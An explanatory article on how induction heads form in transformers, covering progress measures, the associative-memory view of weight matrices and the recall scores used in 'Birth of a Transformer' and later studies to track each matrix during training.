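# Recall scores for individual weight matrices as measures of progress towards induction heads

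## Induction heads and the idea of hidden progress

An induction head is a small mechanism inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It lets the network continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again, the induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". The mechanism has parts in two successive layers, and it usually forms over a short stretch early in training. It is hard to tell from the network's predictions alone whether the parts were improving before that stretch, so researchers have looked for ways to measure the parts directly. One such measure, the recall score, applies to a single weight matrix, which is a grid of numbers that training adjusts. The score is the share of pairs the matrix already returns correctly, out of all those it should store.

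### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, it outputs the probability of each token in its vocabulary being next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so the loss is near zero when that probability is close to one and large when it is close to zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each in a direction that should lower the average loss.

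Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the token embedding. In the simplest design, each position in the sequence also has a vector, the position embedding. The sum of the two is the initial value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds its result to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes the stream as a shared channel between components. At any depth, the stream equals the original embeddings plus everything added by the layers so far. It can therefore hold several facts about a position at once, provided they lie in different directions of the vector space.

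Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head multiplies the stream $x_t$ at the current position by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the stream $x_s$ at each position up to the current one by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The score between the two positions is the dot product

$$(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_s) = x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s,$$

usually divided by a constant. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights $A_{t,s}$ that add up to one, and these weights are the attention pattern. The head then adds the following to the stream at position $t$:

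$$\sum_s A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s.$$

Query-key matching determines where information comes from, and the value-output map $W_O W_V$ determines what information is passed on. Since $W_Q$ and $W_K$ enter the attention score only as a product, a simplified model can replace them with one matrix, which makes it easier to find out what a single matrix has stored.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream at each position into a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Most transformers also have feed-forward layers, which transform each position separately. The basic induction mechanism works without them and appears in models that have only attention layers.

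### How two heads continue a pattern

Suppose token A is at position 5, token B is at position 6, and A appears again at position 20. If the pattern holds, the next token is B.

The first step happens in the previous-token head, in the first layer. Its query-key matching makes each position attend to the one just before it, regardless of the tokens, so position 6 attends to position 5. Its value-output map then adds the identity of A to the residual stream at position 6, which also holds B's own embedding. This record of A must lie in a different direction from A's ordinary embedding, because otherwise a later head could not distinguish a position that holds A from one that follows A.

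The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 20, its query comes from the token there, A, and its keys come from the records of preceding tokens. Position 6 has the matching record, so the head attends to it. The head's value-output map carries B's identity to position 20 in a form that the unembedding converts into a higher logit for B.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, explains why one layer is not enough for this. An attention score depends only on what the two positions contain. Without an earlier head, position 6 contains B and nothing about A, so no choice of query and key can single it out as the position that follows A. The previous-token head is also not enough by itself. If it is perfect but the second layer is still random, no later component uses the information it leaves at position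 6, and the prediction at position 20 is no better than before. Even correct attention in the second layer improves the prediction little if the value-output map distorts B. To a first approximation, the gain in prediction behaves like a product of the parts, so it stays near zero while any one factor is near zero.

Unlike a stored table of common word pairs, the rule works for any A and any B, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English does not help. The head must attend to the token the rule predicts, and its output must raise that token's logit.

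### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers during training. To measure how much a model benefits from context, they compared its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. Until about 2.5 billion training tokens, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15 nats, the unit of loss under the natural logarithm. By about 5 billion tokens the difference had reached roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training, at much the same level in models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the probability the model gives the correct token is, as a geometric average, about one and a half times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

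Induction heads and a small bump in the training loss both appeared in the same window. The bump was the only part of the curve that was not convex. Even a small bump is notable because the curve averages over many thousands of tokens, and most newly acquired skills have far too small an effect to show in it. For the large models, this all happened within the first one or two per cent of training.

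Individual predictions changed as the mechanism implies. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the last token of " The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs in the text, became much easier for the model to predict during the window. The first appearance of " Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because " Mrs" had already been followed by " Dursley" twice. The researchers point out that one passage is only an illustration, but a general improvement in language modelling would not obviously make " Mrs Potter" harder to predict.

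One-layer models never made the change. They had no bump and no induction heads, and they gained little from long contexts. That comparison is weak by itself, since one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many ways, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, the key at each position is an adjustable mixture of that position's ordinary key and the key of the position before it:

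$$\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets the number $\alpha$ separately for each head and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. This supplies by construction what the previous-token head would otherwise have to provide. One-layer models with the modification did learn to use their context, and deeper models learned it earlier than their unmodified counterparts. The result is good evidence that the missing record of the preceding token is what holds a one-layer model back, and that in deeper models the wait for this record accounts for part of the delay.

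The same study's wider claim, that induction heads account for most of what language models learn from context, is better supported for small models than for large ones. Removing the heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the benefit of context. For the largest models, the evidence is mainly that induction heads and in-context learning appear at about the same time. This timing also doesn't establish the order of the changes inside the model. A window of 2.5 billion tokens leaves ample time for the previous-token head to form first and for the matching in the second layer to improve gradually before the predictions change at all.

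### Progress that the loss does not register

A progress measure is a quantity that tracks how far a mechanism has formed, whether or not the model's behaviour has changed yet. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), a paper on delayed generalisation, traces the concept to work on a problem called sparse parity.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained a variety of small networks on that puzzle in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. The input is a string of $n$ entries, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The network has to learn which $k$ entries matter. With 50 entries and 3 relevant ones, there are 19,600 candidate sets, and a guess with two of the three right correlates with the label no better than a guess with none. Loss and accuracy typically stayed flat for a long time and then improved suddenly. Random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but the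 researchers saw no success near the start in a million runs. They then measured the largest change in any single weight since the beginning of training, $\|w_t - w_0\|_\infty$. This number grew gradually throughout the plateau, while the weights on the relevant entries grew relative to the others. Its growth looked different in networks trained on noise.

An idealised network in the same paper makes it possible to calculate how such growth stays out of sight. The network splits the input into $k$ groups with one relevant entry in each, takes a weighted sum of every group and multiplies the sums together. Under continuous training the relevant weights $v_i$ obey

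$$\dot v_i = \prod_{j\neq i} v_j,$$

so each weight grows at a rate set by the product of the others. With three groups and all weights starting at 1, the solution is $v(t) = 1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at $t=1$. If each group has 100 entries, then halfway through, at $t=0.5$, the relevant weights have doubled and the error is still about 49.8 per cent, where pure guessing gives 50. At $t=0.9$ they have grown tenfold and the error has dropped to about 34 per cent. Nothing in the weights jumps at the moment when the error begins to fall. They have been speeding up from the start, and the error responds late because it depends on all three factors together. An induction head also needs several parts to work at once, which makes similar behaviour plausible there, though a plausible analogy is all it is so far.

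Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Grokking is delayed generalisation, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones for a long time, then abruptly succeeds on those too. Their one-layer model learned addition modulo 113 from 30 per cent of all pairs of numbers, and its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. They analysed the finished network and found that it places numbers on circles and adds them by rotation, using five key frequencies. They then used these frequencies to define two measures that could be computed at every earlier stage of training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when just those five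 are removed. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Meanwhile, the excluded loss rose, a sign that the network was coming to rely on the rotation method even for examples it had memorised, and the restricted loss began to fall. The test loss dropped only afterwards, when most of the new mechanism was already in place and the network was shedding the memorised solution.

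These two cases differ in what the investigator has to know. Anyone who has kept a copy of the initial weights can compute the largest weight change without knowing which entries matter. Restricted and excluded loss require the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues identified from the finished network. They also say they have no general way to predict when the transition will come. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive progress measures by analysing the completed mechanism, then apply them to checkpoints saved earlier in training.

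Grokking is also an imperfect model for induction heads. In grokking, the loss on unseen examples plateaus after the training loss is already close to zero, whereas in language-model training, the training loss is still falling when induction heads form. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative results on grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

Defining progress measures is also difficult. Nanda and colleagues describe them as metrics that improve smoothly and precede the new behaviour. Using that definition for induction heads would assume what needs testing, because a measure may track a head's formation accurately and still change only when the loss does. Such a measure would help explain the change but not predict it.

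The open question is whether the parts of the induction head improve measurably before the loss falls and, if so, which measurement shows it. Some researchers use recall scores to test individual weight matrices. Others measure how much attention each head gives to the positions the mechanism requires. Researchers can also predict when the induction head will form from the data statistics and batch size, without examining the model's internals.

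## How a recall score is computed for each weight matrix

Suppose the second layer of an induction head can already match tokens perfectly, but the first layer has not yet written any record of preceding tokens. The second layer then has no records to match, so its ability doesn't show in the predictions or the attention pattern. Anyone who knows which vectors the second layer is meant to match can still test it without text or a working first layer, by constructing those vectors, putting them through the weight matrix and checking whether the right pair gets the highest score.

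The best argument for a recall score depends on knowing each matrix's job. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) presents a task and a small transformer designed so that an investigator can write down the job of every trained matrix before training starts. The targets therefore come from the design, whereas Nanda and colleagues had to find their five frequencies in the finished network.

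### Weight matrices as associative memories

An associative memory returns a stored item when it receives another item linked to it. A matrix can do this for vectors. The outer product $v u^\top$ of two vectors is itself a matrix. Multiplied by $u$, it gives $v(u^\top u)$, which is simply $v$ if $u$ has length one. Multiplied by a vector at right angles to $u$, it gives zero. A weighted sum of outer products can therefore hold many links at once:

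$$W=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j u_i^\top .$$

The $u_i$ are the input vectors, the $v_j$ are the output vectors, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between input $i$ and output $j$. To read one link, an investigator computes the score $v_j^\top W u_i$, which expands to

$$v_j^\top W u_i=\sum_{k,l}\alpha_{kl}\,(v_j^\top v_l)(u_k^\top u_i).$$

If the inputs all have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of the outputs, every term is zero except the one with $k=i$ and $l=j$, so the score is exactly $\alpha_{ij}$.

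A space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ mutually orthogonal vectors, but a residual stream has to carry more than that. For example, 65 token embeddings and 256 position embeddings would already be too many for 128 dimensions. Bietti and colleagues therefore use random vectors, whose entries are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance $1/d$. Each vector has a squared length close to one, and the dot product of two different vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, or 0.09 in 128 dimensions. The vectors are therefore nearly orthogonal, and there can be far more than $d$ of them.

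The remaining overlap causes a little interference. In a matrix that stores 65 pairs, each with strength one, in 128 dimensions, the correct output for any stored input scores about 1. A wrong output scores about zero on average, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.14. The highest of the 64 wrong scores is typically about 0.33, so the correct output almost always scores highest.

Multiplying a vector by a random matrix with entries of variance $1/d$ gives a vector of about the same length that is nearly orthogonal to the original and to all the others. A fixed random matrix can therefore give every token a second vector, which the previous-token head uses to record the preceding token. Attention is almost uniform before training because a random matrix gives nearly every query-key pair a score close to zero.

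There is a theoretical reason to expect training to produce matrices of this form. Bietti and colleagues consider a single matrix $W$ between fixed token embeddings $w_E(z)$ and fixed output vectors $w_U(k)$, which are the rows of the unembedding matrix. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla_W L=\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}_z\big[(\hat p(k\mid z)-p(k\mid z))\,w_U(k)\,w_E(z)^\top\big],$$

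where $p$ is the true probability that token $k$ follows token $z$ and $\hat p$ is the model's estimate. Every term is an outer product of an output vector and an input vector. Suppose the vocabulary has 65 tokens, $j$ always follows $i$, and the untrained model gives each token a probability of 1/65. The first step of gradient descent then adds $w_U(j)w_E(i)^\top$ with a weight proportional to 64/65 times the frequency of $i$, and subtracts a much smaller amount for every other token paired with $i$. Repeated steps only change the coefficients, so the trained matrix is still a weighted sum of outer products, plus a remnant of its random starting value that has little effect on the scores.

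This result covers a single matrix with clean inputs, and the problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. But in a two-layer transformer, each matrix receives sums of several vectors, and its gradient depends on the current values of the other matrices. The result gives a reason to look for associative memories in a transformer, but it doesn't guarantee that the transformer's matrices will store the right pairs.

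### The trigger-output task

The data must make an induction head useful for prediction and make it easy to specify what the head must do. Bietti and colleagues start from a bigram model, which chooses each token using only the one before it. Its tokens are the 65 distinct characters in a small collection of Shakespeare's text, and its probabilities come from how often one character follows another in that text.

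The researchers then change the rule for a few characters in each sequence. These are the triggers, $q_1,\dots,q_K$, and each has an output token $o_k$. Within one sequence, the probability that token $j$ follows token $i$ is

$$p(j\mid i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i=q_k \text{ and } j=o_k,\\ 0 & \text{if } i=q_k \text{ and } j\neq o_k,\\ \pi_b(j\mid i) & \text{if } i \text{ is not a trigger,}\end{cases}$$

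where $\pi_b$ is the Shakespeare bigram distribution. In one sequence, "b" might follow every "a" and "s" every "t". The next sequence gets new outputs, in most of the experiments drawn uniformly from all 65 characters.

Because the outputs change from sequence to sequence, the weights cannot store the link between "a" and "b". The first time a trigger occurs, its output is unpredictable, and the best possible average loss on it is $\ln 65$, about 4.17 nats. From the second occurrence onwards, the output is in the context, and a model that can find it there can bring the loss close to zero. The statistics of the ordinary characters are the same in every sequence, so the weights can store them and the context adds no further information.

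The triggers can be fixed or random. Fixed triggers are the same few characters throughout training, usually the most frequent ones. Random triggers are drawn anew for each sequence, with probability proportional to each character's frequency. Random triggers make the task harder because the model must also infer whether a character is a trigger. An "e" after an "h" could come from a trigger or from ordinary English spelling. Bietti and colleagues found that the model often relies on the copied character when that character would be unlikely to come next under the Shakespeare statistics.

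Before simplifying anything, the researchers checked that the task calls for an induction head by training a conventional two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. On outputs after the first occurrence, it reached over 99 per cent accuracy with fixed triggers and 95 per cent with random ones, compared with around 55 per cent for a one-layer model. The first-layer head always attended to the preceding token. The second-layer head matched only the characters that had been triggers in training when triggers were fixed, but any repeated character when they were random. This difference suggests that the second layer stores which tokens to match, consistent with viewing its attention matrix as a memory.

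### Freezing the network to give each matrix one job

In a conventional transformer, only the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ affects attention, so replacing $W_K$ with $MW_K$ and $W_Q$ with $(M^{-1})^\top W_Q$, for any invertible matrix $M$, leaves every attention score unchanged. Neither matrix alone therefore stores a definite set of associations. The same is true of the value and output matrices. The embeddings also change during training, so a drop in a score computed from them could mean either that the matrix had lost an association or only that the embeddings had changed.

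The simplified transformer in *Birth of a Transformer* avoids these problems by fixing most of the network:

- The token embeddings, position embeddings and unembedding keep their random starting values.
- Both query matrices are the identity, so the attention score between positions $t$ and $s$ is $x_t^\top W_K x_s$, and one matrix per layer does all the matching.
- The first layer's value and output matrices, $W_V^1$ and $W_O^1$, stay random, as does the second layer's value matrix, $W_V^2$.

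Training changes only four matrices. $W_K^1$ and $W_K^2$ control attention in the first and second layers, $W_O^2$ converts what the second layer retrieves into a prediction, and $W_F$ is a linear feed-forward layer after the second attention layer. The model has one head per layer and no normalisation.

Freezing the first layer's value-output map makes the problem somewhat easier. The map sends a token's embedding $w_E(k)$ to a new vector,

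$$w_1(k)=W_O^1W_V^1w_E(k),$$

and because both matrices are random, this vector is already nearly orthogonal to the embedding. The previous-token head has to learn where to attend, but it doesn't have to learn how to write its record. The investigator benefits too, since $w_1(k)$ is known from the first training step and never changes.

### What each matrix should store

In the example from the previous section, A is at position 5, B is at position 6, and A appears again at position 20. Each of the three matrices in the induction mechanism must perform one step.

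First, position 6 must attend to position 5, and in general every position to the one before it. Writing $p_t$ for the embedding of position $t$ and $T$ for the length of the sequence, the target for the first attention matrix is

$$W_K^1=\sum_{t=2}^{T}p_t\,p_{t-1}^\top .$$

This matrix contains only position vectors, so it directs attention the same way whatever the tokens are. The head adds $w_1(A)$ to the residual stream at position 6 through the frozen value-output map.

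At position 20, the current token must match that record. The second attention matrix should link each possible trigger's ordinary embedding, which is in the query, to the record of the same token in the key:

$$W_K^2=\sum_{k\in Q}w_E(k)\,w_1(k)^\top .$$

$Q$ contains only the triggers if they are fixed, and every token that could become a trigger if they are random. If the first layer works perfectly, the stream at position 20 is the sum of A's embedding, the position vector $p_{20}$ and a record of the token at position 19. The stream at position 6 is the sum of B's embedding, $p_6$ and the record of A. Multiplying out the attention score gives nine terms, one for each pairing of a vector from position 20 with a vector from position 6. The target matrix makes the term that pairs A's embedding with the record of A about 1 and leaves the other eight near zero.

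Finally, the model must turn the retrieved token into a prediction. The frozen matrix $W_V^2$ turns B's embedding into $W_V^2w_E(B)$, and the output matrix has to convert that into the vector that raises B's logit:

$$W_O^2=\sum_{k=1}^{N}w_U(k)\,\big(W_V^2w_E(k)\big)^\top ,$$

where $N$ is the vocabulary size. The sum includes all 65 tokens, because any of them can be an output. The position vector and the record of A also pass through $W_V^2$, but the target matrix doesn't link them to anything.

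These formulas show one way for the network to solve the task, and the recall scores test whether gradient descent finds it. A trained matrix doesn't have to equal its target to pass this test, because it can be larger, smaller or noisier and still store every association.

### The recall formula

Let $M$ be the set of target associations for a matrix $W$. Its recall score is

$$R(W)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\mathbf 1\Big\{\arg\max_{j'}\,v_{j'}^\top W u_i=j\Big\}.$$

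For each pair, the investigator multiplies the input vector $u_i$ by the matrix and computes the score of every candidate output. The pair counts as 1 if the correct output has the highest score and as 0 otherwise. The recall score is the average of these values.

A matrix with three inputs and three candidate outputs is enough to show the calculation. The correct answers lie on the diagonal:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
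|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | **0.30** | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Output 2 | 0.10 | **0.08** | 0.20 |
| Output 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | **0.25** |

The correct output has the highest score for input 1 (0.30) and input 3 (0.25). For input 2, the correct output scores 0.08, less than output 3 at 0.12. Two of the three associations are right, so the recall is 2/3. The margins, meaning the correct output's score minus the highest score among the other outputs, are 0.20, −0.04 and 0.05 for inputs 1 to 3. The recall score uses only their signs, so the first and third associations count equally even though the first has a much larger margin.

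An untrained matrix will get some associations right by luck. If all candidates are equally likely to come first, the chance level is one divided by the number of candidates:

| Matrix | Input vector | Correct output | Associations | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_K^1$ | $p_{t-1}$ | $p_t$ | $T-1$ | $1/T$ |
| $W_K^2$ | $w_1(k)$ | $w_E(k)$ | one per possible trigger | $1/65$ if all tokens compete |
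| $W_O^2$ | $W_V^2w_E(k)$ | $w_U(k)$ | 65 | $1/65$ |

For the output matrix, random guessing would score about 1.5 per cent, or one token in 65. If the guesses are independent, an untrained matrix gets four or more tokens right only about 2 per cent of the time, so even a score of 10 per cent is good evidence that the matrix has learned something.

When the triggers are fixed, the researchers test $W_K^2$ only on those triggers, since the task doesn't require it to store other tokens. This makes the score much coarser. With five triggers, for example, it can only be a multiple of 20 per cent, so a single correct match by chance looks like substantial progress.

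For $W_K^1$, the paper also uses smaller time windows, which restrict the test to early positions. Testing these separately is useful because only later positions can use a record. In a sequence of 256 tokens, 250 positions can use the record at position 6, but only six can use the one at position 250. A first layer that is accurate early in the sequence may therefore be good enough for the induction head even if its recall over all positions is mediocre. Scores for different windows are not directly comparable. If a window of 64 positions also limits the candidates to 64, the chance level rises from 0.4 to 1.6 per cent, and the correct candidate has to outscore fewer incorrect candidates.

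### Comparing keys or comparing queries

For the output matrix, the recall formula and the network both take a retrieved token and compare the scores of all possible predictions. The direction of the comparison is less clear for the attention matrices.

In the target for $W_K^1$, the key's vector $p_{t-1}$ is on the right, as the input, and the query's vector $p_t$ is on the left, among the candidate outputs. With $t = 6$, the printed formula fixes the key at position 5 and checks which query gives it the highest score, whereas softmax fixes the query at position 6 and compares the keys. *Birth of a Transformer* writes the same matrices in an appendix with the query on the right. Under that convention, the formula would compare keys for a fixed query, as softmax does. It is unclear from the paper which comparison produced its published scores, and only the code that computed them could settle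 this.

Comparing keys instead of queries can change the result. If the rows of the example table are queries and its columns are keys, the calculation above compared queries within each column. Comparing keys within each row also gives a recall of 2/3, but the margins become 0.20, −0.12 and 0.13. If the 0.12 in the bottom row were 0.07, comparing queries would give a recall of 1, while comparing keys would still give 2/3.

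Comparing queries can also penalise differences that have no effect on attention. Adding the same number to all of one query's scores leaves its softmax weights unchanged. Yet if every score in the bottom row rises by 0.30, output 3 overtakes output 1 in the first column, and the recall from comparing queries falls from 2/3 to 1/3, while the recall from comparing keys stays the same. The two methods agree when a matrix has stored all its associations cleanly and with similar strengths, so the ambiguity matters most for partly trained matrices, whose scores would have to show early progress.

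The printed formula also leaves out the rule that a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. When $W_K^1$ gives its highest score to a pair whose key comes after the query, the formula counts an error, although the network would never compare that pair.

### A different measure for the feed-forward matrix

The feed-forward matrix $W_F$ has the job of predicting ordinary characters, those that are not triggers, from the current character alone. A recall score doesn't suit this job, because most characters have several plausible successors. The matrix should return the whole distribution $\pi_b(\cdot\mid i)$. In principle, it can do so as an associative memory with strengths equal to log probabilities:

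$$W_F=\sum_{i,j}\log\pi_b(j\mid i)\,w_U(j)\,w_E(i)^\top .$$

The logit of token $j$ after token $i$ is then approximately $\log\pi_b(j\mid i)$, and softmax converts the logits back into the bigram probabilities. If $j$ never follows $i$, the probability is zero and has no finite logarithm, so the logit must be a large negative number instead.

To test the matrix, the researchers use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They pass each token's embedding through $W_F$ and the unembedding alone, which gives a predicted distribution $\hat p(\cdot\mid i)$, and compare this with the Shakespeare frequencies:

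$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat p(j\mid i)\,\log\frac{\hat p(j\mid i)}{\pi_b(j\mid i)} .$$

A lower divergence is better, and zero means the distributions are identical. Unlike recall, the divergence depends on the strengths of the associations as well as their order. It has no fixed upper limit, so its curve, unlike a recall curve, does not show what fraction of the associations has been learned.

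The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If the true probabilities of two characters are 0.9 and 0.1 and the model gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.51 nats with the model's distribution first, as in the formula, and 0.37 nats with the true distribution first. Many of the 4,225 possible character pairs never occur in the Shakespeare text, but softmax gives every pair a positive probability, so the formula as printed divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. To get a finite value, the calculation must either handle the zeros specially, for instance by smoothing the frequencies, or put the true distribution first. Putting the true distribution first would also match the training loss, which differs from that divergence only by a constant.

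The divergence for a fully trained $W_F$ may not reach zero when the triggers are random. Any character is then sometimes a trigger, and when it is, a randomly chosen output follows its first occurrence. The best prediction from the current character alone is therefore a mixture of the Shakespeare frequencies and the output distribution, so a matrix that learns this mixture will diverge slightly from the Shakespeare frequencies.

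## What the recall scores showed during training

In-context accuracy, which counts only the outputs after a trigger's first occurrence, was at least 95 per cent for the conventional two-layer transformer and about 55 per cent for the one-layer model. Even 55 per cent is far above chance, probably because a trigger's output appears unusually often in its own sequence. A model can therefore do fairly well by guessing whichever character is over-represented. Accuracy is evidence of an induction head only when it is well above that level.

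Bietti and colleagues computed recall scores throughout the training of their simplified transformer to see when each matrix acquires its associations. The model had 128-dimensional embeddings, and they trained it using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, in which each step partly continues in the direction of earlier steps. Each batch contained 512 sequences of 256 characters, newly generated for that batch, and they measured accuracy on it before using it for training. Unlike in the grokking experiments, memorised examples therefore cannot inflate these accuracies.

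### Training with some matrices frozen

In the first experiment, the researchers isolated the induction head by removing the feed-forward matrix $W_F$ and computing the loss only on outputs that the context determines. Each sequence had five random triggers. They froze some of the three remaining matrices at their random starting values until iteration 300, when the model had processed about 39 million characters.

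Training only the output matrix $W_O^2$ taught it the correct associations, but in-context accuracy stayed poor. With random attention matrices, the second layer attends almost evenly to all the characters in the sequence so far, so $W_O^2$ receives an average of them. The right character is always part of that average, so $W_O^2$ can learn to convert each retrieved character into a prediction, but the model still can't determine which character to predict.

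In the opposite arrangement, with $W_O^2$ frozen, the two attention matrices learned none of their associations. Once $W_O^2$ had its associations, the attention matrices could learn theirs, and accuracy became nearly perfect.

Of the two attention matrices, $W_K^2$, which matches the current token to the record of a preceding token, was easier to learn with $W_K^1$ frozen than $W_K^1$ was with $W_K^2$ frozen. $W_K^2$ depends on records from the first layer, but even a random first layer supplies them faintly. If position 6 attends evenly to the first six positions, it receives a record of the token at position 5 at one sixth of full strength, mixed with five others. $W_K^2$ can start learning from that, whereas a sharper record from $W_K^1$ is of little use until the second layer can match it. Training both attention matrices together seemed to work better still, and Bietti and colleagues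 suggest that improvements in one may help the other.

The model therefore tends to learn the matrices in the reverse of the order in which it uses them. *Birth of a Transformer* states more strongly that $W_O^2$ "can and must be learned before the key-query matrices". The experiment directly supports "can". Its evidence for "must" is that the attention matrices made no progress during 300 iterations of one set-up, but they might have with more time or a different starting point.

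A proof for a different task makes the stronger claim more plausible. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to decide whether a target symbol occurs anywhere in a string. The model has to learn from labelled examples which symbol is the target. It has one attention weight and one output weight per symbol, and both sets of weights must single out the target. They tracked the target's output weight minus the largest output weight of any other symbol, and did the same for the share of attention on each symbol. Each difference is in effect a margin for a single association. When they trained both layers together, the output margin grew before the attention margin appeared.

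They then proved that the order of training matters. Suppose training starts from uniform attention, takes one gradient step on the attention weights and then trains only the output weights. However long the second phase lasts, the loss for some target symbol stays above a fixed positive value. Training only one of the two layers fails in the same sense. Training succeeds if it takes one step on the output weights, then one on the attention weights, and then trains the output weights further. Intuitively, attention sets the mixture of different symbols' outputs, and changing the mixture has no effect while those outputs are all the same.

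Han and Ghoshdastidar write that earlier studies, including the one by Bietti and colleagues, did not explore which layer needs to be learned first. This understates the freezing experiment by Bietti and colleagues, which compared the two orders directly. Han and Ghoshdastidar do provide a proof, but it covers a task with no previous-token head and no copying, so it cannot establish what an induction head requires.

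### Early positions before late ones

In the freezing experiment, $W_K^1$ stored the associations for positions below 64 much faster than those for later positions. Bietti and colleagues attribute this to the training signal, which mostly trains early positions to attend to the preceding one. The model needs a record at only one earlier occurrence of a trigger to find its output, and the first occurrence usually comes early in the sequence. The separate recall score for early positions is therefore more informative here.

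A later study, *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2024), also found the weakness at late positions. Wang and Sato trained two-layer transformers on the same kind of data, again with 256-token sequences, and applied the recall score to $W_K^1$. Their formula fixes the query's position and finds the highest-scoring key, so it makes the same comparison as softmax. When each absolute position had its own embedding, $W_K^1$ failed to store most of the associations beyond position 128.

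They also trained a version with relative positions, in which the key contains a vector for its distance from the query. $W_K^1$ then has to link every token to the single vector meaning "one position back", and it can learn each link from the token's occurrences anywhere in the sequence. This version stored over 90 per cent of its target associations. The two scores are not strictly comparable, since one counts positions and the other counts tokens, but the models clearly fail in different places. Slow learning at late positions is due to how the simplified transformer represents position, so it need not occur in other designs.

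How much the missing associations matter depends on how common the triggers are. Wang and Sato describe a sequence whose trigger first appears after position 128 as contrived but possible. Such sequences are rare when the trigger is common. If a character makes up 5 per cent of the text and occurs independently at each position, only about one sequence in 700 has none in its first 128 positions. For a character at 1 per cent, however, the character first appears in the second half and then repeats there in about one sequence in ten. A model could therefore have high average accuracy and still fail regularly on rare triggers, and the recall score for late positions would show the cause.

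### Training all the matrices together

The freezing experiment shows only what each matrix can learn under imposed conditions. Bietti and colleagues also ran an experiment in which all four trainable matrices, including $W_F$, change at once and the loss covers every character.

The model learned the ordinary character statistics first. Its loss on characters that follow non-triggers fell quickly, and so did the divergence between the predictions of $W_F$ and the Shakespeare frequencies. The recall score of $W_O^2$ also rose early, but in-context predictions improved only mildly. The full mechanism took longer, probably because the attention matrices were learned more slowly. Later in training, the measures for both $W_O^2$ and $W_F$ became slightly worse even though the model had learned the task.

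The early rise in the $W_O^2$ score is the most relevant result for the idea of hidden progress. The attention matrices were free to train in these runs, so the gap between the score and the predictions arose from ordinary training. The predictions did improve a little when $W_O^2$ learned its associations, so someone watching the in-context loss carefully might have noticed a change too. The recall score should therefore be compared with the loss on trigger outputs alone. The average loss over all characters is a much weaker basis for comparison because it also includes the large, early improvement in ordinary character prediction.

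### Finding the cause of slow learning

Recall scores can also help explain why one training run is slower than another. Bietti and colleagues found three changes to the data that could delay in-context learning: using fewer triggers, using only rare fixed triggers, and replacing fixed triggers with random ones. All three keep the loss on trigger outputs high for longer, but the scores for individual matrices suggest two different causes.

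When triggers are few or rare, the delay appears to come from $W_O^2$. This matrix has to learn an association for each of the 65 possible outputs from the outputs that follow triggers. A batch of 512 sequences with five triggers each contains 2,560 draws of an output, or about 39 for each character if the draws are uniform. With one trigger per sequence, there are about eight for each character. When triggers are rare, the number of draws stays the same, but each output appears in fewer predictions, and in some sequences the trigger never occurs twice.

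With random triggers, the delay appears to come from the attention matrices. Five fixed triggers require only five associations in $W_K^2$, and every sequence can help train all of them. If any character can be a trigger, $W_K^2$ needs up to 65 associations, and an average character serves as a trigger only about 39 times in a batch. Characters that are rare in Shakespeare serve as triggers far less often, because the researchers drew random triggers in proportion to character frequency.

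The researchers present both explanations as hypotheses, and the second calls for particular caution because the recall test for $W_K^2$ covers many more associations when the triggers are random. The score would probably rise more slowly even if the matrix learned each association equally fast. A fairer comparison would test both models on the same characters after the same number of training examples per character. An intervention would be even more convincing. If $W_O^2$ is the bottleneck when triggers are few, starting the run with a correct $W_O^2$ should remove most of the delay.

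The distribution of outputs also affects learning. The researchers trained some models on outputs drawn uniformly from all characters and others on outputs drawn from the Shakespeare bigram probabilities, which often made a trigger's output a character that would plausibly follow it anyway. Models trained on uniform outputs did well on both kinds of test sequence, but those trained on bigram outputs lost accuracy when the test outputs were uniform.

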